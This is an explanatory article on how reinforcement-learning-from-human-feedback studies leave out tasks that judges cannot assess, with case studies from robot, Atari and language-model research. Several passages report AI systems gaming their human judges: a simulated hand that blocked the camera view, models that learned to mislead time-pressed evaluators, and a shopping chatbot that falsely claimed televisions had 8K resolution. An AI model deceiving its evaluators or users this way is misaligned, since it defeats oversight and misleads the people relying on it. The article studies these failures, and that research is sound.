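# Tasks left out of human-feedback research because people cannot judge them

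## How human judgments become data, and where tasks drop out

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of what it does. Programmers can write a rule for scoring a chess game, but not one for judging whether a story is engaging or an explanation is clear. In RLHF, people instead compare examples, and a second program learns to predict their answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) popularised the current form of the method with simulated robots and Atari games, and AI companies later made it a standard part of building chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

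RLHF requires people who can tell a good result from a bad one. For plenty of useful tasks, the people a research team can hire cannot do this in the hours it can pay for. Researchers avoid these tasks, change them until people can judge them, let judges skip them, or delete them afterwards. The published results therefore describe only a selected part of the work that RLHF is supposed to help with.

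Developers no longer rely on human feedback alone to shape a language model. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which he was still revising in November 2026, places RLHF within "post-training", the stages that follow a model's initial training on a large body of text. Another of these stages is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each result, as it can for a sum or a coding puzzle. Developers use human judgment where no such check exists, so it now matters most on the tasks where researchers have the least to check it against. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a public collection of human comparisons from the chip company NVIDIA, gives story-writing as an example: nobody can easily verify creativity, pace or plot.

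### From a comparison to a training signal

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes RLHF as three linked processes: collecting feedback, modelling it, and optimising the AI system against that model.

1. The system produces outputs, for instance two replies to the same request.
2. A judge, who may be a contractor, a hired expert or an ordinary user, compares the two and records which is better.
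3. Researchers fit a reward model to many such comparisons. This is a program that takes in an output and returns a single number, its prediction of how well people would like it.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the system so that its outputs earn higher numbers from the reward model. The round can then start again with fresh outputs.

The usual link between the comparisons and the numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. If the reward model gives output A the score a and output B the score b, the predicted probability that a judge prefers A is

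P(A preferred to B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

If a = 2 and b = 1, the gap is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73. Scores of 12 and 11 would also give 0.73 because, as Lambert points out, only differences between scores matter. Fitting the reward model means reducing a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the judge's actual choice. If the judge picks A, the penalty is 0.31 and the fit widens the gap a little. If the judge picks B, the penalty is 1.31 and the fit narrows the gap.

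A judge may also call the pair a tie. Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote each way, which pulls the two scores together. When a judge answered "can't tell", meaning that the pair couldn't be compared, they left the pair out of the data, so it adds no penalty and changes no score. But the reward model still scores both outputs, and any others like them, by extrapolating from pairs that somebody could compare, so the missing judgment isn't visible in the finished system.

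### Judges and what they are given

The medium is the material the judge has to judge from, such as a two-second clip, a text on a screen, or a set of documents in a file viewer, together with the time allowed. A task is judgeable for a given judge and medium if the judge can tell better results from worse ones, so the same task can be judgeable with one judge or medium and not with another.

Suppose two people each try to bake a lemon cake that tastes good. Anyone who tastes both cakes can compare them. Someone who sees only photographs can tell which cake rose higher and which has neater icing, but not that one baker forgot the sugar. Only the medium has changed, not the task or the cakes. The person with the photographs will probably still pick a winner if pressed.

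Judges fail for at least four reasons, and the remedies differ.

Sometimes what annotators are shown leaves out a fact they need to make a judgment. Casper and colleagues recount an experiment in which people trained a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object, judging from flat images of a three-dimensional scene. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, because from that angle the annotators could not tell whether it had reached the object. A second camera might have been enough to show the difference. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) develops a mathematical theory of judges who see only part of what happened.

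A judge can also have everything needed to judge a task except enough time. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question was right, using a reference passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The correct answers came from groups of three to five people who had judged the same questions with no time limit, so people could judge these questions, but the three-minute limit made them hard.

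A lack of expertise can look like a lack of time, but extra time does little to fix it. When Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) built *HelpSteer2*, the predecessor of HelpSteer3-Preference, they filtered out prompts that contained code because their annotators did not know how to program. For the later dataset, the NVIDIA team recruited people with software engineering experience. This let them include coding tasks, which make up 8,857 of the 40,476 samples. Recruiting experts has limits, though, because for some tasks there may be no better expert to hire. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people checking machine-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors despite having unlimited time. They class missing information and haste as problems that better RLHF could address, but the difficulty of the task itself as a fundamental limit.

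The remaining reason people cannot judge some tasks is that the outcome has not happened yet. Shopping advice is good if the purchase turns out well, but a customer who rates the advice at the end of the chat doesn't yet know whether it will. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained shopping chatbots on these immediate ratings, with a language model playing the customer. During training, satisfaction rose steadily while the real value of the purchases fell, eventually below that of buying nothing. One chatbot told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the options had 8K resolution, when none did. Training on ratings given after a simulated outcome reversed the decline in value.

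Waiting for a task's outcome does not always show how good the work was. In *JudgmentBench*, a study of how lawyers grade AI-written legal work, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that a strong brief can lose because of the facts or the judge's preferences, and a weak one can win because the law favors it. Court decisions therefore make a poor answer key (a set of known correct answers for scoring judgments or outputs).

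### Four places to lose a task

Every study has a starting list, the full set of tasks it could have used, even if nobody writes the list down. An exclusion removes a task, part of a task or a single item from this list, and it can happen at four stages.

- Task choice, before any judge is involved: HelpSteer2's filter on prompts containing code.
- Task editing, where the task stays and a part of it goes: Christiano and colleagues removed a penalty for large motor forces from their robot tasks, since a viewer cannot see force.
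- Skipping by the judge: for HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators outside the coding group had to flag any request that needed real programming and leave it unrated.
- Later filtering, once the judgments are in: Wang and colleagues dropped HelpSteer2 prompts on which annotators' helpfulness ratings lay too far apart.

Some tasks are dropped at these stages for reasons other than being hard to judge. The flags in HelpSteer3-Preference also cover personal data, requests for unsafe content and requests that the models could not carry out, such as summarising a web page they were unable to open. A total of "skipped" items that combines these with requests beyond the annotator's knowledge would not help much in estimating how many tasks people could not judge, unless the reasons were also reported.

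The stage at which a task drops out affects whether readers can later tell that it is missing. Items that were skipped or filtered out can be counted because they were once in a database. Tasks that a team never chose often leave no record. For example, if a team never considers six-month engineering projects because no judge could sit through one, its database has no entry to mark as missing.

Researchers may leave exclusions unreported, report them without a count, or report and count them. A single paper can mix these. In HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues explain their rule for code prompts but give no count. They do give a figure for the disagreement filter, which removed about 10% of samples, or roughly 1,200 prompts, and left 10,681. They also report that roughly half of all annotations were left out of the final dataset. That figure counts individual ratings rather than prompts, and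 a prompt could lose two of its five ratings and still stay in.

This is more disclosure than is usual in the field. The same paper notes that Meta disclosed only that it had used over a million comparisons for Llama 2. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. For most deployed systems, then, outsiders can't tell which degree of disclosure applies, because no account of the data is available.

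An exclusion is quiet when researchers don't report it, report it without a count, or report it properly but forget it when they draw their conclusions. The last kind is easy to commit. A paper can describe the exclusion carefully in its methods section and still make claims about "tasks" in general in its abstract.

### Exclusion, error and disagreement

Two other things can go wrong with human judgments, and both get mixed up with exclusion.

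One problem is that a judge gives a mistaken answer and the item stays in the data with a bad label. In a dataset with no items missing, Wen and colleagues found that their time-pressed evaluators approved wrong answers more often after RLHF than before it.

A study's payment rules can discourage evaluators from saying they can't tell. To encourage evaluators to commit to an answer on programming questions, Wen and colleagues paid $2 for "unsure", $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence and $1 for a wrong one. An evaluator who thought the odds were even could expect $5 on average from a confident guess, but only $2 from admitting doubt. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this incentive and warn against reading the confidence figures as true probabilities. A study that pays this way will collect few can't-tell responses, and the low count is very little evidence of how many items people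 could judge.

The other is honest disagreement, where two people may both understand a pair of answers but want different things. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two collections of comparisons and found that annotators diverged on over 30% of examples. More than 75% of those disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or a vague request. For example, when asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53, and neither reply is better for everyone. A standard reward model still gives each reply one score, which is why Casper and colleagues doubt that a single reward function can represent a varied population.

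A rough way to distinguish items that nobody could judge, wrong verdicts and honest disagreements is to ask what would change if the judges had a better medium, more time and more knowledge. They could then judge the items that nobody could judge before, and they would correct the wrong verdicts, but people who honestly disagreed would still disagree.

Researchers can seldom run that test on a finished dataset, and filtering out samples with high disagreement is not a substitute. Wang and colleagues removed HelpSteer3-Preference samples on which annotators differed widely, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that someone had missed something important. The filter does not distinguish between these causes. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, traces it to interacting sources in the data, the task and the annotators, so even a close reading of a single item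 may not settle why people disagreed about it. A disagreement filter removes both tasks that people couldn't judge and tasks that they judged well but differently.

Leaving tasks out is not a fault in itself, since asking people to rate code they can't read would have made HelpSteer2 worse. Whether the gap matters depends on what the data is later used to claim. The missing code prompts probably matter little for a claim about English conversation, but they matter a good deal for a claim about everything people ask of a chatbot, because programming is a large share of that and the dataset provides almost no information about it. The question for each documented case is therefore whether the missing part changes what the study is taken to show.

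## Robots and Atari games judged from two-second clips

The 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues are a good first case, partly because a lot of later work copies their set-up and partly because the paper's appendices print the judges' instructions in full. Those appendices show tasks dropping out at task choice, task editing and skipping by the judge, but not at the fourth stage, later filtering.

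### The experiments

The team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, tested whether a system could learn a task without access to its score, using only people's judgments of which of two short clips looked better. They used eight simulated robot tasks, such as getting a one-legged "hopper" to move to the right, and seven Atari games, including Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. All fifteen have a programmed reward, which the researchers hid from the system during training and used afterwards to measure how well it had done.

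Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task, then compared pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds, typically taking three to five seconds per pair. Each robot task used 700 human comparisons and each game used 5,500, which took between half an hour and five hours of human time per task. Because time was short, one of the authors judged the clips for two of the robot tasks. Each result with human feedback comes from a single run, while the other curves average five runs for robot tasks and three for games. A difference on any one task could therefore be due to chance.

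On the robot tasks, learning from 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with the programmed reward. Results on the Atari games were more mixed, but the system still learned a good deal on most of them.

Two seconds can be enough because the reward model scores moments, and the reinforcement learning algorithm adds those scores up over a long stretch of play. A judge therefore only has to recognise a good moment, such as a ball going past the opponent's paddle. The instructions tell judges to decide only on events they "actually witness in the clip", and the Atari version adds that it doesn't matter whether one player has more lives or has reached a later level. Christiano and colleagues tried to use the shortest clips that people could judge efficiently. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on.

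This also limits which tasks the study can include. Its stated aim was to handle tasks where people can recognise the behaviour they want, even if they can't demonstrate it. The benchmark tasks suit that aim unusually well, since their rewards depend mostly on positions, speeds and points. The team also taught three behaviours that had no programmed reward: a backflip, running on one leg, and driving level with other cars. Anyone can spot these in a short video, and the team judged them itself. The paper opens with two examples of goals that are hard to program, cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A two-second clip of someone stirring the egg would not show whether they had salted it.

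Christiano and colleagues don't list any tasks they considered and rejected, so nobody can tell how many tasks this first exclusion removed. It may not have been deliberate, since the seven games were the same seven that an earlier, well-known Atari paper had used.

### The penalty for effort

Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for large torques (the turning forces at a robot's joints), which viewers can't see. They mention this change only in an appendix.

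For a running robot, the edit looks roughly like this:

before: r = v − c·|u|²

after: r = v

Here v is the speed to the right, |u|² is the sum of the squared torques, and c is the weight on effort. Consider two invented gaits with c = 0.1. Under the original reward, a thrashing gait with a speed of 3.0 and a squared torque of 15 earns 3.0 − 1.5 = 1.5, while a smooth gait with a speed of 2.8 and a squared torque of 5 earns 2.8 − 0.5 = 2.3. The edit reverses this ranking, so the thrashing gait earns more.

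So the finding that human feedback nearly matches ordinary reinforcement learning applies to robot tasks with no penalty for effort. It is not evidence about drawbacks that a judge can't see, such as a physical robot's energy use, heat and gear wear. The team could have measured the problem with one more run, by training a robot on human comparisons and scoring it with the penalty left in, but they report no such run. The loss in score might have been small, either because the penalty was small or because wasteful movement also tends to look bad.

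The authors disclosed the edit, and it was right for a study of whether a system can learn what people see. With the penalty left in, a poor score could have meant either that the system had failed to learn from its judges or that the judges could teach it nothing about torque, and the authors couldn't have known which.

Only the paper's appendix mentions that the team removed the torque penalty for the judges' sake, so effort no longer counts. The introduction still claims that a little human feedback is enough to learn "most of the original RL tasks". The main text says that the team made small modifications to the robot tasks to avoid giving away information about the task through the environment. That explanation fits another change, which stopped an episode from ending when the robot fell over, but it doesn't fit the removal of the torque penalty.

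### Pairs marked "can't tell"

The instructions tell judges to click "can't tell" if they don't understand a clip or find it hard to evaluate. This answer kept the pair out of the data.

Judges of the games were instructed to keep "can't tell" answers to a minimum unless they were truly confused, but judges of the robots were not. Judges of the games also had to play each game for five minutes before they started. This is a better way to reduce "can't tell" answers because it helps people judge more clips. Asking people to hold back only turns some of these answers into guesses. Christiano and colleagues partly protected against guesses by fitting the reward model on the assumption that 10% of answers were random, but they made no similar allowance for missing pairs.

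In the pendulum task, the system has to keep a pole balanced upright. The instructions tell judges to expect "a lot of 'can't tells'" because the pendulum will be off the side of the screen. As a partial fix, they tell judges to rate a pendulum that is visible and hasn't fallen above one they can't see. The reward model can learn from these answers that balancing in view is better than leaving the screen, but not whether an unseen pendulum was upright or had fallen. This doesn't matter if the best behaviour happens to be on screen, but judges will mark down a pendulum that balances perfectly just past the edge.

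The authors predicted that they would get many of these answers but never report how many they got, for the pendulum or any other task. It is also unclear whether the 700 comparisons are pairs that judges saw or pairs they answered, since the paper refers to 700 "queries" in one place and 700 "labels" in another.

### Comparing people with a judge that always answers

Much of the paper's evidence comes from a synthetic judge, a program that compares the true rewards of two clips and picks the clip with the higher reward, or declares a tie if they are equal. It never returns "can't tell", and it can compare clips just as well when a pendulum is off the side of the screen as when it is in the middle.

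On the robot tasks, human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient. On the games, human feedback often did about as well as synthetic feedback that used 40% fewer labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest that labelling errors, inconsistency between contractors, or the contractors' uneven pace might explain this shortfall.

Unanswered pairs could also have contributed. If judges were shown 5,500 pairs and answered "can't tell" on 40% of them, 3,300 usable answers would remain, and even a judge who never made a mistake would look like a synthetic judge with 40% fewer labels. Nothing suggests that the share was close to that high, and the 5,500 may count only answered pairs. But without knowing how many pairs went unanswered, a reader can't tell how much of the gap comes from wrong answers and how much from missing ones. The difference matters because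 more careful contractors would help with wrong answers, while missing ones call for longer clips or a wider view.

Comparing human and synthetic feedback would be unfair even with equal numbers of labels, because the synthetic judge's labels cover situations that people had to leave blank. People also sometimes taught something different from the programmed reward, with better results, and a single curve combines both effects. On the "ant" robot, human feedback clearly beat synthetic feedback, apparently because the instructions asked judges to prefer a robot that was standing upright. In the driving game Enduro, judges rewarded any progress towards passing another car, and the system outperformed one trained on the real score.

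In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (2024), Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues at Apple trained a simulated two-legged walker to stand, walk and run. They sent every pair of clips to 50 people and discarded the pair if "cannot tell" won the vote. They had people label 200 pairs in each round but needed only 100, so the discarded pairs didn't shrink the training set. In the first round, when the walker was still flailing and all three tasks used the same clips, they also removed the discarded pairs from the synthetic judge's set, so that people and the synthetic judge labelled the same material.

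On that basis, human feedback produced better walkers than the synthetic judge did. On a scale where a walker trained on the true reward scores 1.0, the human-trained walkers scored 0.66 for standing, 0.87 for walking and 1.01 for running, compared with 0.54, 0.69 and 0.96 for those trained with the synthetic judge. Metcalf and colleagues attribute the difference to ties. People often saw no winner between two flailing walkers, but the synthetic judge never declared a tie, so its labels included strong preferences that meant little.

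Later in training the order reversed. After the last round of feedback, the human-trained walker scored 0.61 at standing and the synthetic-trained one 0.96, with smaller gaps for walking and running. Metcalf and colleagues think people give less useful guidance once all the clips look close to the goal. By then, though, the two kinds of judge were seeing clips from different walkers, so the later scores don't compare them under the same conditions.

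### Qbert, the failure that stayed in

In Qbert the player hops around a pyramid of blocks, changing their colour. The system eventually performed nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning when trained on synthetic feedback, but it never got past the first level when trained on human feedback. Christiano and colleagues suggested that short clips of this game "can be confusing and difficult to evaluate".

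"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" includes Qbert in its results, plots the failed run next to the others, and suggests that the game's short clips may have been hard to judge. Dropping Qbert for that reason would have been easy to justify and would have made the Atari results look better. But readers would have lost the paper's clearest sign that short clips have limits as a way to collect human feedback.

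The reason they gave is still a guess about one run, and later evidence only partly supports it. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up from the same two organisations, tested Qbert again with clips of the same length, about 1.7 seconds. This time human feedback did not do clearly worse than synthetic feedback on Qbert. But the learner also had recordings of an expert playing and used a different learning algorithm, so the result doesn't show that the clips were clear. Ibarz and colleagues compared the reward models and found that the human-trained one missed fine distinctions over short stretches of Qbert, such as whether the player had covered one tile or two, though this hardly mattered over longer stretches.

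The clips probably did lose some detail in 2017, but that loss alone doesn't explain why the system couldn't finish the first level. Comparing the share of "can't tell" answers on Qbert with the share on the other six games would have been an easy way to test the original guess.

### The 2018 follow-up

Like their predecessors, Ibarz and colleagues discarded any pair of clips that an annotator couldn't compare, and they don't report how many they discarded. Most of their experiments had no such pairs because a synthetic judge did the labelling, which let them run far more experiments than they could have with human annotators. People labelled clips in only one of the training set-ups.

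Ibarz and colleagues also dropped Space Invaders, because they had no expert recordings for it, and added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, in which a player has to explore for a long time before scoring. These games are a much harder test of two-second clips than Pong, because most clips from Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye contain no points. Such a pair counts as a tie under the synthetic judge. The human annotators tended to prefer clips in which the character seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, and Ibarz and colleagues found that this created "reward pits", which trapped the system in repetitive and fruitless behaviour.

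A two-second clip can't show whether exploring helped, so annotators often should have answered "can't tell", or at least "tie", but they picked a winner anyway. Something similar happened in Pong and Breakout, where they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, perhaps partly because a hit is easy to spot in two seconds and a point often falls outside the clip. The system could then benefit from missing the ball, since the restart offered an easy hit. Telling people to judge only what they see works when an action's value is visible in the moment, which it wasn't in these games.

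Ibarz and colleagues list four possible causes of poor results with human labels: the reward model fits the data badly, the system fails to maximise the learned reward, annotators make mistakes, or annotators want something other than the game's score. They estimate that their annotators got 5% to 10% of labels wrong, and test the effect of such errors by adding mistakes to the synthetic judge's answers. The effect was minor in most games but serious in Montezuma's Revenge. They don't list discarded pairs as a possible cause or test their effect, although they could have made the synthetic judge skip some pairs just as easily.

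### Simulated judges that skip

In *B-Pref*, a test built at Berkeley, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) argued that a perfect synthetic judge is unrealistic and offered a set of flawed ones. These include one that picks the wrong clip 10% of the time, one that gives more weight to the end of a clip, and one that skips some comparisons.

The skipping judge discards a pair when both clips score below a threshold. Lee and colleagues set this threshold at a tenth of the system's current average score for a clip of that length. If the system averages 500 points in a 1,000-step episode, it averages 25 points per 50-step clip, so the judge skips any pair in which both clips score less than 2.5.

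Systems learning a hard task, making a four-legged robot walk, did better when trained with the skipping judge than with the perfect one. Judges that gave wrong answers often did serious damage. These results are a decent argument for offering a "can't tell" button, since a missing answer seems to do less harm than a wrong one. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, also cite evidence that letting people reject a comparison reduces errors in the labels.

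It is weaker evidence that the gaps of 2017 were harmless, because the simulated judge skips for a different reason. It reads the true reward, knows that both clips are bad, and throws the pair away. A person watching an empty screen where the pendulum used to be doesn't know whether the clip is good or bad. Pairs of bad clips are also the ones a system can best afford to lose, since it leaves that behaviour behind as it improves. (Lee and colleagues aren't entirely consistent about their own judge. They define it as skipping pairs in which neither clip contains the desired behaviour, and later describe it as skipping pairs with similar behaviours.)

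In 2017, Christiano and colleagues drew up about ten times as many candidate pairs of clips as they needed and showed people the pairs on which the predictions of several reward models differed most. Lee and colleagues found that choosing pairs by uncertainty led to more ties from a simulated judge, and also to better learning. If people react the same way, the 2017 procedure selected pairs that were harder than average to judge.

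### Avoiding the unclear pairs

More recent studies on robot tasks treat unclear pairs as a waste of the judge's time and try not to generate them.

In *CLARIFY*, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025) use a simulated judge that skips any pair of clips whose rewards are too close. They checked this rule against people, who answered more often and more accurately as the difference in reward grew. Their method uses the skipped pairs to learn which clips resemble each other, and is then more likely to ask about clips that don't. With real people judging a walking robot, it reached an average return of 421, compared with 266 for a rival method with the same number of questions.

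Mu and colleagues report that skipping makes standard methods perform worse, whereas Lee and colleagues found that it could help. These results don't clearly contradict each other, because the studies use different tasks and training data, and the CLARIFY results include no run of the standard methods without skipping. The simulated judges also differ, though neither represents a judge whose view is blocked. One skips pairs of bad clips, while the other skips near-ties, including those between two good clips, so there is no reason to expect the same effect from both.

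Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025), in *DAPPER*, go further and change the robot's behaviour. They train a second model to predict whether a person could decide between two ways of walking, and then reward the robot for being easy to tell apart from its earlier versions. With their settings, the reward during training is

r = 0.4 × (predicted preference) + 0.6 × (predicted ease of telling apart)

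More than half the weight therefore goes to helping the judge. In the paper's simulations, this cut the number of questions needed, most of all when the simulated judge found small differences hard to see. The data uses one label for both "equally good" and "hard to rank", so nobody can separate the two afterwards. Most of the experiments use a simulated judge calibrated on five people. Those five had to compare only the height and tilt of the robot's body and ignore its gait, although the target behaviours also include a trot and a crawl. This is task editing again, because the simulation applies the calibration beyond the features that people were asked to look at.

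Avoiding unclear pairs makes sense if they are near-ties, because either answer would do. But using only the clearest pairs can make training worse. When Mu and colleagues did this, the success rate on a dial-turning task fell from 77.5% to 61.3%, probably because those pairs were too similar to one another. Metcalf and colleagues found that walkers trained on the 100 pairs people agreed about most scored 0.56 for walking, against 0.87 for walkers trained on a random 100. And if a pair is unclear because people can't see something important, a method that learns to avoid such pairs will make that blind spot permanent.

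Unlike the two Atari studies, these later ones do say how often people failed to choose.

| Study | Answers available besides left and right | Pairs without a judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | tie; can't tell | not reported |
| Ibarz and colleagues | tie; can't compare | not reported |
| Metcalf and colleagues | tie; cannot tell | at most 27 of 200 in a round (13.5%) |
| Mu and colleagues | skip | 37% with their method, 47% with the rival method |
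| Kadokawa and colleagues | can't decide | about 60% of the most similar pairs, none of the most different |

The two highest figures include ties, because those judges had no separate button for them. Metcalf's judges had the same four options as the 2017 contractors, so 13.5% is the closest comparison. That figure could easily be too low as a guide to 2017, because Metcalf dropped a pair only when "cannot tell" won a vote among 50 people. In 2017, one contractor's "cannot tell" was enough to drop a pair, and the instructions for the pendulum task told contractors to expect to give that answer often.

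## Text answers that judges skipped or disagreed about

By 2019, OpenAI was applying human feedback to text as well as video clips. Between 2020 and 2022, its researchers published papers on summaries of Reddit posts, then long answers to questions, then replies to whatever customers typed. The models are outdated, but the papers show how researchers continued to leave tasks out when they moved to language models.

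Reading a text answer takes minutes, while watching a video clip takes two seconds. Judges of text can see the whole answer, which seems like an advantage over a short clip, but most people can't tell whether a paragraph about tax law is correct by reading it.

### Reddit posts for a general reader

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. Judges chose which of two summaries better conveyed the post to someone who would read only the summary.

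The team started with a public collection of about 3 million Reddit posts. They removed duplicates, follow-ups whose titles began with "Edit" or "Update", posts on certain topics such as suicide, and posts longer than 512 tokens. They also kept only posts from subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) that they considered "understandable to the general population". This left 287,790 posts, about one in ten. They then applied further rules, mainly that the poster's own summary had to be 24 to 48 tokens long, which left 123,169.

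The subreddit list is the rule that deals with what people can judge, but there is no separate count of the posts it removed. A table of the 29 remaining subreddits shows part of its effect. Two relationship forums supply over 60% of the posts, and there is no forum for programming or mathematics. Some posts come from forums for legal and medical questions, but judging the summaries doesn't require a lawyer or a doctor, because the judge only checks each summary against the post.

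Stiennon and colleagues tested the finished models on news articles without further training. The summaries were almost as good as those from a model of the same size trained on news, so models trained on relationship advice could still summarize other kinds of text. But newspapers also write for the general population, so this test doesn't cover the technical posts that the list left out.

### Questions that judges could flag

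Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained WebGPT to search the web and write paragraph-length answers. Nearly all the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a subreddit where people ask for simple explanations.

Nakano and colleagues note that checking the facts in an answer often takes expertise, even with a search engine. They therefore had the model collect quotations from web pages as it browsed. Judges had to decide whether each claim was supported by a reliable reference or was common knowledge, but they didn't have to do independent research. Even so, comparing two answers took about ten minutes.

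This is task editing, and it made many more questions judgeable. The cost is that support isn't the same as truth: a claim that faithfully repeats an error from a reputable page counts as supported. (Judges may also approve answers that mislead them, which is a separate problem.)

Judges read the question first and could flag it if it made no sense or shouldn't be answered, which ended the comparison. Towards the end of the project, the team removed this option because they felt judges were overusing it. They don't report how many questions judges had flagged. The contractors were paid by the hour, so they had little to gain by skipping a hard question, and some of the flags may have been justified. Without the option to flag, judges' preferences on the same questions would have looked like any others in the data.

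Nakano and colleagues collected 21,548 comparisons and released the 19,578 that they considered suitable for training a reward model. The description of the release gives no reason for excluding the other 1,970, about 9% of the total.

The paper's two main results also come from judges with different means of checking facts. Judges who could see references preferred the model's answers to those of human demonstrators 56% of the time. A new group, who saw no references and had to check facts with a search engine, preferred the model's answers to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. These judges had a checkbox for questions that made no sense and were told to "use this sparingly". The higher figure comes from the judges who were less able to check facts, and Nakano and colleagues consider the 56% more meaningful, partly because accuracy is so hard to assess without references.

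### Requests outside the labelers' knowledge

InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, used human feedback on a much wider range of tasks than earlier research had. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had about 40 contractors rank several replies to each of some 33,000 prompts, most of them from OpenAI's customers. They point out that public datasets favoured tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering. These tasks made up only about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

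Labelers skipped prompts where the task was very unclear. They also generally skipped evaluations that needed expertise they lacked, a rule the paper mentions only in a footnote. Ambiguous prompts that stayed in made up about 8% of the prompts used to train the reward model, but the paper gives no figure for the prompts that labelers skipped.

The footnote matters because it is attached to the claim that InstructGPT could answer questions about code and follow instructions in other languages, although both were rare in its training data. Ouyang and colleagues found this promising. They report that for English requests, labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, the model it was built from, 85% of the time. For code and other languages, they offer a few examples with hand-picked prompts and say that they didn't track these abilities quantitatively, so their measurements cover roughly what the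 labelers knew enough to judge. One of the printed answers about code isn't quite right.

Ouyang and colleagues also stopped asking whether each reply was "potentially harmful", because labelers had to speculate too much about how someone would use the text. They replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether a reply contained violent content or denigrated a protected class. Labelers can judge these by reading the reply, but they can't see the harm that plausible bad advice does when someone follows it. The main text explains the change, so readers at least know that the later results on harm cover what a labeler could see.

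Most comparisons went to a single labeler to save money. When several people judged the same items, they agreed about 73% of the time. A different labeler would presumably have reversed many of the single labels, and the data doesn't show which ones.

### How an agreement filter works

When several people judge each item, researchers can remove the items they disagree about.

1. They give each item to several judges, often three or five.
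2. They measure agreement, for instance by counting votes for the most popular answer or taking the gap between the highest and lowest rating.
3. They set a threshold, such as "all three must agree".
4. They delete the items that fall short, and label the rest with the majority answer or the average rating.

The aim is to get rid of careless labels, but careful people also disagree about hard items. Suppose a careful judge picks the better of two answers 95% of the time on easy items and 60% of the time on hard ones, while a careless judge picks at random. If the judges work independently, the chance that all three agree is:

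| Item and judges | Calculation | All three agree |
|---|---|---|
| Easy item, three careful judges | 0.95³ + 0.05³ | 86% |
| Easy item, two careful judges and one careless | 0.5 × 0.95² + 0.5 × 0.05² | 45% |
| Hard item, three careful judges | 0.6³ + 0.4³ | 28% |
| Item that nobody can judge | 0.5³ + 0.5³ | 25% |

With these invented numbers, a hard item that three people judged carefully is more likely to be removed than an easy item that one of the three didn't read. If every judge is careful, about 686 of 800 easy items and 56 of 200 hard ones remain, so the share of hard items falls from 20% to under 8%.

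The filter also keeps a quarter of the items that nobody can judge, because the three judges' guesses happen to match. Of the hard items it keeps, 23% have the wrong label because all three judges made the same mistake.

Real judges aren't independent, which can make this worse. If they all favour the longer answer whenever they are unsure, they will agree on items that none of them can judge. In their study of legal work, Yang and colleagues warn that judges who agree closely may be responding to surface cues rather than quality.

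### Four filtered datasets

Researchers filtered data by annotator agreement before RLHF. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015), Bowman, Angeli and colleagues introduced SNLI, about 570,000 sentence pairs labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Nearly 57,000 pairs received five labels each, and about 2% of these had fewer than three matching labels. Bowman and colleagues left those pairs out of their experiments but kept them in the published files, marked with a dash.

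That 2% doesn't measure how many pairs were hard to judge, because with five votes and three possible labels, a pair lacks a majority label only if the votes split 2–2–1. Random guessing would produce that split 37% of the time (90 of the 243 possible combinations), so 63% of pairs would still get a majority label. The five actual labels all matched on only 58% of the pairs.

*GPQA* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023) uses a much stricter filter for its difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Two experts in the field checked each question, and three skilled people from other fields tried to answer it using the web. The extended set has 546 questions, the main set 448, and the strictest subset, called Diamond, 198. Diamond consists of questions that both experts got right, with a narrow exception for experts who recognised a clear slip, and that most of the outsiders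 got wrong.

Of the 546 questions in the extended set, 348 (64%) are not in Diamond. Some were left out because an expert got them wrong and others because they were too easy for outsiders, but the set sizes don't show how many were left out for each reason. An expert's wrong answer can mean that the question is faulty or only that it is hard. Experts scored 65% on the extended set, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes they later recognised, so at least some of the questions they missed were sound. Dropping doubtful questions makes sense for a benchmark, which needs a reliable answer key, but it makes a high score on Diamond weak evidence of performance on questions that specialists disagree about.

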